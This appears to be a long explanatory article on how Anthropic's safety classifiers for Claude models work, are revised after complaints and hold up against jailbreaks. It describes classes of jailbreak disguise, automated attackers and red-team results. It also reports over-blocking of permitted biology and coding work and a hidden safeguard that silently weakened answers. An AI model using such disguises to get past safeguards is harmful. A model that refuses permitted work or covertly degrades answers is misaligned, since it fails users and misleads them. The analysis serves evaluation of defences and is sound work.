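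In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10 percent of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77 percent of that total, so to save much more, the team needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

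*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a system that uses two classifiers in sequence to check for requests about cyberattacks. A cheap classifier scores each request first. The system accepts its verdict if the score is very low or very high, and calls on a language model only for scores in between. One version had a lower overall error than the language model alone, though the margins of error overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. The upper threshold saves money, but a harmless request that scores above it gets no second check.

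When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack as less than half as bad as a missed attack. These weights make sense for a service used mostly by people outside security, but they mean that more of the remaining mistakes affect security professionals.

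### Probes

The almost free first stage was a probe. When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and the function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the chat model has already processed the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a version of Google's Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

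Because the probe is so simple, a single odd token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average in deployment, so that only sustained high scores stop an answer.

The other mistake comes from the labels, which apply to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those as harmful too. To avoid this, the team weights the training loss at each position t in proportion to exp(zₜ/τ), where zₜ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Low scores on a harmless opening then add almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange later turns harmful. The probe is still penalised heavily for a high score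 anywhere in a harmless exchange.

Very long inputs make the problem worse. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of harmless long prompts, but it missed 99 percent of attacks because averaging in so much harmless text lowered their scores. Another design relied on the highest scores anywhere in the prompt. It missed none of the attacks but flagged 82 percent of the harmless prompts. The design they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts. DeepMind used these findings when it added probes to Gemini, Google's chat model.

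Anthropic's probe caught almost as many recorded jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science requests, so the team doesn't let it block anything alone. When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls the larger classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Together they caught more attacks than either did alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Pairing two classifiers that both read text helped less because they agreed more closely.

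More recent work suggests that a more elaborate probe can do better by itself. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built by the AI company Reflection AI, with about 350,000 adjustable numbers and a running memory of the conversation. The researchers trained it on more than a million labelled passages so that it could learn to flag a harmful request without flagging the refusal that follows. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult set. On new sessions, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text and was held to the same limit.

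Kimi K3 was a general model following written instructions, so this comparison does not show that a probe would beat a purpose-trained classifier like Anthropic's. Kimi K3 also made fewer mistakes on ordinary work, flagging one of 3,217 harmless coding sessions while the probe flagged 18 (0.56 percent). The probe had more chances to be wrong because it checked each session token by token, while Kimi K3 evaluated each session as a whole. Even so, the probe's 18 false flags would still interrupt programmers.

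### Which part bought which gain

Cunningham and colleagues measured each step separately. In the table, "cost" is the extra computing the classifiers need, with the older design set at 100. A "serious jailbreak" got answers to more than five of eight restricted questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic |
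|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Refusals fell with the introduction of the exchange classifier. The first cascade left them almost unchanged, and the final system refused slightly more often than either, which is consistent with the probe's weakness on harmless science. Differences this small are uncertain, however, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times.

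The cascades and the probe mainly saved money. The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software, rather than the system's structure, cut the cost to a third. The first cascade roughly halved what remained, and replacing its first stage with a probe cut it by another factor of eight. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers would add about 1 percent in total to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the system of early 2025.

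Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original system, based on the 0.38-point increase of 2025. Compared with the older design in the table, the rate fell from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, or about a third. Both calculations are correct, but the smaller drop is the better guide to what the new parts achieved, because the team built that version of the older design for the comparison.

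The 0.05 percent applies to rules about CBRN weapons, which are much narrower than Fable 5's rules at launch.

### What the first stage misses

A cascade can catch only the harmful exchanges that its first stage flags. If the first stage flags a share d₁ of harmful exchanges and the second blocks a share d₂ of those, the cascade detects d₁ × d₂ of them. If both shares are 95 percent, it detects about 90 percent. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the threshold of their first cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-teaming examples, and accepted the extra computation needed to check more harmless exchanges.

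A small academic experiment shows that a first-stage classifier can miss many harmful prompts. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) of the University of New Brunswick initially used a classifier to score each prompt, and only prompts it flagged as risky received further protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful test prompts, or 39 percent. Those 116 accounted for 73 percent of successful attacks, so a harmful prompt was about four times as likely to succeed if the classifier had cleared it.

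The gate is only loosely comparable to Anthropic's cascade, because it switched on defences that reworded or marked the prompt rather than a second classifier, and it protected models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also cleared 39 percent of harmful prompts, far more than a developer would accept for a commercial service. But even a much better gate would apply no further defence to the prompts it clears.

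Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and protected every request. In their final design, the model is reminded to treat the user's text with caution, then rereads its answer in a separate step and withholds it if it looks harmful. On the fixed set of test prompts, attacks on one model, Qwen2.5, succeeded 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without the defence. An attacker allowed ten attempts still succeeded on 45 percent of the harmful tasks.

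The improvement came with more wrongful refusals. On 250 safe prompts written to resemble dangerous ones, the rate rose from 9.6 to 19.6 percent with Qwen2.5 and from 8 to 25.6 percent with Llama 3.1. The check on the finished answer caused only 20 of the 113 wrongful refusals across the two models, while the reminders added before the answer caused most of the increase. Yet the check provided most of the design's advantage over the simpler defences, so checking finished answers seems to catch attacks with fewer wrongful refusals than making the model wary of every question.

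### What a synthetic test can show

Developers often have to test a classifier on invented prompts, because real dangerous requests are rare and sometimes secret. Anthropic did this when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, on a classifier to detect nuclear weapons work. The agency could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude, NNSA staff gave the company a list of signs that separate weapons work from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine and policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of test prompts, and the agency checked the results.

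The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. Harmful prompts make up a tiny share of real traffic, so the test is a poor guide to how many of the classifier's alarms would be correct in practice.

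Zero false positives is also a weaker result than it appears. If the test had 400 prompts, about 110 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 2.7 percent would have about a one in 20 chance of getting all 110 right, yet it would wrongly flag 27,000 of every million harmless conversations. A larger test of the same kind would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the kinds of conversation its writers thought to include.

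Anthropic's writers had produced clear examples of harmful and harmless prompts. When the company began using the classifier to monitor part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that mentioned nuclear weapons only in discussing recent events in the Middle East. Another system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. This works for reviewing conversations afterwards, but a classifier that has to stop an answer while the model is writing it must act before more conversations are available.

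Cunningham and colleagues also tested their final system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic without affecting what users see. The 0.05 percent figure comes from one month of this testing, between December 2025 and January 2026. Because nearly all real requests are harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the share of requests flagged, even if nobody checks each one. A shadow deployment does not show how many harmful requests the classifier missed, because no one knows how many there were. To estimate how many it misses, developers still depend on invented attacks and on people they pay to try to break the system.

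## How do developers narrow a classifier after complaints?

Developers narrow a classifier by rewriting its rules, generating new training examples from them and retraining it. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. It loosened the cybersecurity classifier in September and reported a further drop in blocks with Fable 5.2 in November. The announced drops were all large in percentage terms, but they are hard to interpret, because blocks can fall when a classifier becomes more accurate, when its rules allow more, or when it applies the same rules more leniently.

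### The correction cycle

Developers begin with requests that a classifier blocked, perhaps wrongly. Users report many of them. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy". Developers also have a commercial reason to listen. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, a company founder, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

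The developer then has to decide which blocks were errors, and for that it needs a written scope. Anthropic published one for cybersecurity when it brought Fable 5 back after the June suspension. It has four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block |
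| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Under this scope, blocking a debugging request is an error, but blocking a penetration test is not, even if the tester has the client's permission. It is unclear whether blocking a third-tier request is an error, because much of that tier lies in the safety margin.

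The fix depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose Fable 5 blocks someone who asks what a low iron reading in a blood test means. If the rules already allow the question, the developer needs more training examples like it. If the rules restrict it, as they did at launch, the developer must first write a new rule allowing questions about ordinary lab results, then generate examples from that rule and retrain the classifier.

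Before release, the developer checks that the new classifier still catches harmful requests. This matters more after the developer loosens a rule, because an attacker could use any permitted topic to disguise a dangerous task, for example by presenting it as a clinical question.

The same round of retraining can add harmful examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier on exchanges that broke its rules, which it had collected and altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible.

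### The August revision of the biology classifier

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules and released the new classifier about two months after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic says it described the harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It does not name the experts or say what they objected to.

The new rules let people ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and the biology that students learn. Health professionals also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", and offers separate access programmes for that work.

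Some users were still unimpressed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It also reports that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task while Anthropic was adjusting the safeguards.

Anthropic's main evidence of improvement is that biology fallbacks fell by 85 percent in its own testing. That figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were errors. If the update cut fallbacks from 1,000 to 150, the remaining 150 could all be virology requests that the rules still restrict, or they could include many student requests that the classifier should have allowed.

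The figure also gives almost no information about missed harmful requests, because harmful requests are so rare that the total number of fallbacks would barely change if a classifier stopped catching them. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99 percent of the time or 80 percent.

The 85 percent figure gives some idea of how broad the old rules were. If the new classifier still blocks nearly all the research requests that the old one blocked, at least 85 percent of the old fallbacks must have been for requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Most of those blocks were correct under the June rules but would be errors under the August rules.

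In September, Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its new biology safeguards fire 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The company had given the same figure in August, but for all biology fallbacks, including those for research.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 900 of the original 1,000 fallbacks were for elementary questions and 100 were for research that stays restricted. Under the September description, 135 elementary fallbacks and the 100 research fallbacks remain, so the total falls by 76.5 percent to 235. Under the August description, only 150 fallbacks remain. At most 50 of those can be elementary, so elementary fallbacks fall by at least 94 percent. The two descriptions agree only if there were hardly any research fallbacks originally or if those also fell by 85 percent. Such a fall in research fallbacks would mean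 that the classifier was blocking much less of the work it was supposed to keep blocking.

### Fable 5.1 and the search for vulnerabilities

Anthropic made a similar claim about cybersecurity when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. At the top of the announcement, it says the new safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, but further down it tells Claude Code users to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. These are different measurements because an intervention is any block, including a correct one.

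Anthropic acknowledges that part of the drop comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which people write, but not in the compiled binaries that computers run. It is still not allowed to write exploits. Anthropic had already applied the same policy to Opus 5.

The earlier rules sorted flaws by how difficult they were to find. Anthropic placed flaws that other models could find in the low-risk tier and those that only Fable 5 could find in the high-risk tier. A classifier can hardly apply such a rule, since nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The new rule is more permissive, and it is also easier to apply because a classifier can usually distinguish source code from a binary.

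Anthropic says its revised policy also let it block fewer requests for secure coding and patching, which it had never meant to restrict. A plausible reason is that requests to fix a program look much like requests to search it for flaws. Once both are allowed, the classifier no longer has to distinguish between them.

How much of the 60 percent comes from the policy and how much from a better classifier depends on a number that Anthropic has not given. Let v be the share of the old cybersecurity blocks that fell on source-code searches, and suppose that all of these disappeared. If the other blocks fell by a share g, then

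(1 − v)(1 − g) = 0.4.

If none of the old blocks were for source-code searches, other blocks fell by 60 percent. If source-code searches made up 30 percent of the old blocks, the others fell by 43 percent, and if they made up half, the others fell by only 20 percent. If they made up 60 percent, the policy change would account for the whole improvement.

Two of Anthropic's tests help to separate the effect of the new policy from improvements in the classifier. In one, Anthropic sampled real requests for help finding vulnerabilities and used a language model to grade them. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive requests than Fable 5 and about as few as Opus 5, as expected under the new policy. In the other, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer defensive coding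 tasks than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The old rules already permitted debugging and patching, so the second result is better evidence that the classifier had improved.

Fable 5.1's classifiers also caught every example in Anthropic's test set of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is some reassurance, but a test on which a classifier gets everything right is too easy to reveal a small loss of accuracy on harder cases. Anthropic says an automated attacker that could adapt its approach did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which makes a large loss less likely.

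Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the stricter classifier from the end of June. Some of the 60 percent may therefore reflect only the removal of extra blocks on routine coding that Anthropic had expected that classifier to cause.

Even after the reduction, the safeguards measurably lowered performance. Anthropic reported that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

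When the safeguards intervened, Opus 4.8 took over and presumably solved some of the tasks. The classifiers must therefore have interrupted at least about 5 percent of attempts, and probably more, unless chance differences between the runs account for part of the gap. These tasks are difficult, so the rate for ordinary programming may be much lower.

### Fable 5.2

Ten weeks later, Anthropic reported another large reduction in blocks, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). In the company's early testing in the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent.

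These three figures also suggest that by the autumn about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, assuming nearly all the rest concerned biology. If w is the cybersecurity share, then 60w + 40(1 − w) = 55, so w is about 0.75.

Pogorelec lists familiar restrictions for Fable 5.2: penetration testing, writing exploits and most biology research. No obvious policy change explains the drop this time, so a better classifier or a higher threshold is more likely to be the cause. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If that is right, a higher threshold cannot explain much of the drop.

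Multiplying the two cybersecurity reductions gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 84 percent fewer blocks than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. This is only a rough estimate, because the September figure counts interventions per session in Claude Code and the November figure counts blocks across three products. The number of blocks can also fall without any change to the classifier, because a virologist who has learned that Fable will not help may go straight to Opus 5.

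### The safeguard that users could not see

People could complain about biology and cybersecurity blocks because they saw a notice that Claude had switched models. Fable 5's restriction on building advanced AI models originally came with no such notice. Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, writing that the safeguard would use "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" and that users would not see them. The company expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

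Anthropic argued that the restriction would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Hiding a safeguard from such people may make sense, because if they see a block, they know to try again with different wording. But a researcher whom the classifier flags by mistake may build on the weakened answer without knowing that anything is wrong. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, complained to Goldman's readers about the secrecy rather than the classifier's accuracy, objecting to losing access "in an under the table fashion".

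Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would add to its power. Telling users about the restriction addresses Lambert's complaint much better than Howard's.

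The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The change let users see when they were blocked but left the restriction itself in place. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But users could now recognise and report those errors, so the company could begin to correct them in the same way as the others.

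### A higher threshold or a better boundary?

Anthropic's diagram of the August biology update arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful and shows the classifier's boundary moving closer to the harmful end. Anthropic explains that the classifier had become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. A developer could also move the boundary in that direction by raising the threshold of an unchanged classifier.

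The two changes have very different consequences. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and it blocks 10 percent of harmless requests and 95 percent of harmful ones. The developer wants to cut false positives by 85 percent, so that the classifier blocks only 1.5 percent of harmless requests.

| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
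|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10% | 95% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 1.5% | 78% |
| Better classifier | 1.5% | 95% |

Raising the threshold makes the classifier miss 22 percent of harmful requests instead of 5 percent. To avoid this, the developer has to improve the rules, training data and models enough to move the centres of the curves for harmful and harmless requests about 30 percent further apart. Users would notice the same improvement either way.

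An outsider can see whether a request gets through but not its score. They can still learn a good deal by sending the same requests to the old and new versions, including some that the rules still restrict. If the new version blocks fewer harmless requests and at least as many restricted ones, the developer has almost certainly improved the classifier, since raising the threshold alone would tend to let more of both through. If it also blocks fewer restricted requests, the developer may only have raised the threshold.

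The outsider also has to leave out requests that the policy now treats differently. Otherwise a policy change, such as permission to search source code, will look like greater accuracy. The published tiers make this possible for cybersecurity, and debugging is a good test because Anthropic has listed it as harmless throughout. Biology is harder because the August rules favour education but restrict virology, and Anthropic's post does not explain which takes priority in an exam question. The testers who put 120 exam questions to Fable 5 in June could repeat their high-school biology questions and expect most of them to get through, but their virology questions would be difficult to score.

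With about 60 restricted requests for each version, such a test would usually detect a fall in the detection rate from 95 to 78 percent. Detecting a fall from 95 to 90 percent would take about 430 for each version, and someone who sends hundreds of restricted requests may look like an attacker. The outsider must also have tested the old version before the update, because the developer may not leave it available afterward. Anthropic can run both versions on the same requests at any time, so it could settle the matter for the biology update by publishing the two detection rates alongside the 85 percent figure.

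## How well do classifiers hold up against reworded requests?

A classifier that catches nearly every openly harmful request may catch far fewer disguised ones. In tests, the classifiers on Claude models have stopped most publicly known disguises, but skilled testers have found new ones that worked at least partly, sometimes within hours. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected people to try such disguises, because an unguarded version would help criminals carry out cyberattacks that could make them money.

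### Rewording without bad intent

Most people who reword a blocked request probably just want an ordinary answer. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for software developers, Anthropic advises rephrasing requests to avoid biology and chemistry where an application doesn't need them. It also recommends short, simple standing instructions, since long ones full of conditions can look like an attempt to hide something. A developer who follows this advice produces the same sequence as an attacker: a blocked request, a changed request and then an answer.

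The earlier example of 10 million exchanges had 95 correct blocks and about 5,000 wrong ones. Even if correctly blocked users were five times as likely as wrongly blocked ones to reword their requests and try again, they would account for only about 9 percent of the new attempts. Repeated blocks are somewhat better evidence of bad intent, and Anthropic has suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Under Fable 5's launch rules, however, a virologist would also have set them off repeatedly in a normal day's work.

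### How people disguise a request

People who want restricted help change their requests in three broad ways. Some change the framing so that a harmful task appears to be part of an acceptable activity. Others disguise the wording to avoid naming the restricted subject plainly. Others surround the request with text that changes how the chat model or the classifier interprets it.

Anthropic's training examples include restricted and harmless requests in the same range of styles. Style therefore gives little clue to the correct label, and the classifier has to learn to recognise the subject of a request. It can then often recognise that subject in new wording, as long as the wording is not too different from the training examples.

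A disguise also has to get a request past the classifier while keeping it understandable to the chat model. This is possible partly because the chat model is usually larger and can interpret text that the classifier cannot. But handling disguised text makes the chat model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by giving Claude Opus 4 the science questions in GPQA Diamond under two different disguises. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one disguise and 32.3 percent with the other. Random guessing on these four-choice questions would score 25 percent, so one disguise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the other about 85 percent. The researchers found the difference between the two worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

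### When has an attack succeeded?

An attacker who gets past the classifier may still receive a refusal from the chat model, or a vague or wrong answer. A test that counts every unblocked reply as a successful attack would therefore exaggerate the danger.

For its public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic had Claude compare each reply with one from a model without safeguards and decide whether the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions overall and 10 percent of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that fixing this would have changed 0.26 percent of the results. For the later system, Cunningham and colleagues checked each reply against a list of required points.

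Both methods measure detail, but a detailed reply can still contain a mistake that would make it useless in a laboratory. An attacker could find out whether it does only by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Replies to cybersecurity requests are easier to grade, because a tester can run the program in an isolated environment and see whether it works.

Testers also distinguish between a jailbreak that works on one request and a universal jailbreak, which works across a class of requests. Building a weapon requires answers to many questions, so someone who had to find a new jailbreak for each one would need much more time and skill than someone with a universal jailbreak.

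### The tests of 2025

Anthropic tested its first prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Participants counted as active if they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. None got all ten answers. But the prototype also refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so the test showed that a very strict system could hold up without showing whether a usable one could.

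Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on the more usable version, and about 440 succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 16 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that stops one wording tends to stop similar ones. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection when attackers can keep trying.

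From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical weapons, in a challenge with eight questions. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and the 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The borderline one needed substantial changes for some questions, and the participant had to supply parts of one answer. The other two participants used more than one technique to get detailed answers to every question.

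Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned at once from the automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have retrained them after the first success.

The successor system held up better than the older design. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours testing it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and none that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers had found four jailbreaks that drew such answers from the team's version of the older design, after an average of 27 hours each.

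Bounty participants had also found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, the first cascade. But the researchers add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had lacked the skill or the tools to find them, so their failure against the final system is less reassuring.

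### Claude Fable 5

According to Fable 5's system card, Anthropic asked testers to get the model to carry out tasks such as writing ransomware, exploiting software flaws and compromising a target system, not just answer questions. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that any failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The tests all concerned cybersecurity, so they are a poor guide to how well the biology classifiers would hold up.

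When nobody tried to evade them, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs in ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model attacks flaws in a browser's software. But the flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done a good deal of work by then.

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, organised a public bounty with Anthropic for jailbreaking Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. By 5 June 2026, participants had spent roughly 1,000 hours on about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two jailbreaks worked on individual tasks, both of which were among the simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

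The public bounty looks less thorough when measured in hours than in attempts. Its 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, and the figures for the 2025 tests are similar. Many attempts were probably small variations on the same idea. Participants also had no API access, which limited automation, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Anthropic built an automated tester that could try again after a failed attempt, using a version of Opus 4.7 that does not decline harmful requests. The tester had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a task, and it could split the task into parts. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that the tester succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unrepresentative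 of real attacks, and that some required little more than encrypting files on another computer. The company had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on a more complex and realistic task.

The difference between 5.4 and 56.6 percent also reflects different rules. Opus 4.8 had its usual safeguards, which have a smaller safety margin, so it would have completed some of these tasks for anyone who asked in the right way. Fable 5's classifiers were harder to evade and were also set to block more, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

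The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made the most progress against the launch version. Its red-teamers took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute was still improving the attack when Fable 5 came out. It warned that the time taken did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because its staff had little time to adapt their methods to long tasks.

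Another outside tester, which Anthropic does not name, got a very different result with the same safeguards. It combined harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers had been trained to recognise known techniques, while the institute's staff had invented or adapted one that the training did not cover. If so, a small team of specialists could make progress in an afternoon, even though an attacker who copied a jailbreak from the internet would fail.

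The remaining tests fit this pattern. 10a Labs, a security company, spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed. Its testers found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together, as well as to risky keywords. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming specialist, exploited a flaw in Firefox using Opus 4.8 with the Fable safeguards. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

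In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is an outside opinion, but Anthropic relayed it and gave no figures.

### Fable 5.1 and a change in what counts

In September, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 and found that they held up about equally well. It had first added seven tasks and stricter checks to its automated test, so the results can't be compared with the 5.4 percent from June. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 without getting a complete working exploit from it alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

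Gray Swan used its own automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even with no successes on 100 harmful questions, the true success rate for such questions could be as high as 3 percent.

In another Gray Swan test, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in 24 code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure, because by then its rules allowed the model to search source code for flaws. Under the June rules, some of these replies could have counted as minor jailbreaks. Changing a classifier's scope therefore changes how robust it appears, even if attackers get the same text.

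### The public claim of June 2026

Shortly after Fable 5's release, a jailbreak specialist known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents together to get information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what appeared to be Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model.

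Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny got the model to continue after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the classifiers running. It also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted replies, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

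Much of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that 86 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against Claude without classifiers, it was counting attacks that got past only the model's trained refusals. By that definition, Pliny talking Fable 5 out of a refusal would be a jailbreak if the reply was harmful. It would still be weak evidence about the classifiers, particularly on a subject such as psychological manipulation, which they were not built to cover.

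The factual part of the dispute is harder for outsiders to settle. A screenshot does not prove which model wrote a reply, and Opus 4.8 normally answers requests that are blocked on Fable 5, which may explain some of the replies that Anthropic said Fable 5 did not write. Anthropic can check its own records, but it has an interest in the result. If the information was general and public, Anthropic's conclusion about the danger is right, whatever the technique is called.

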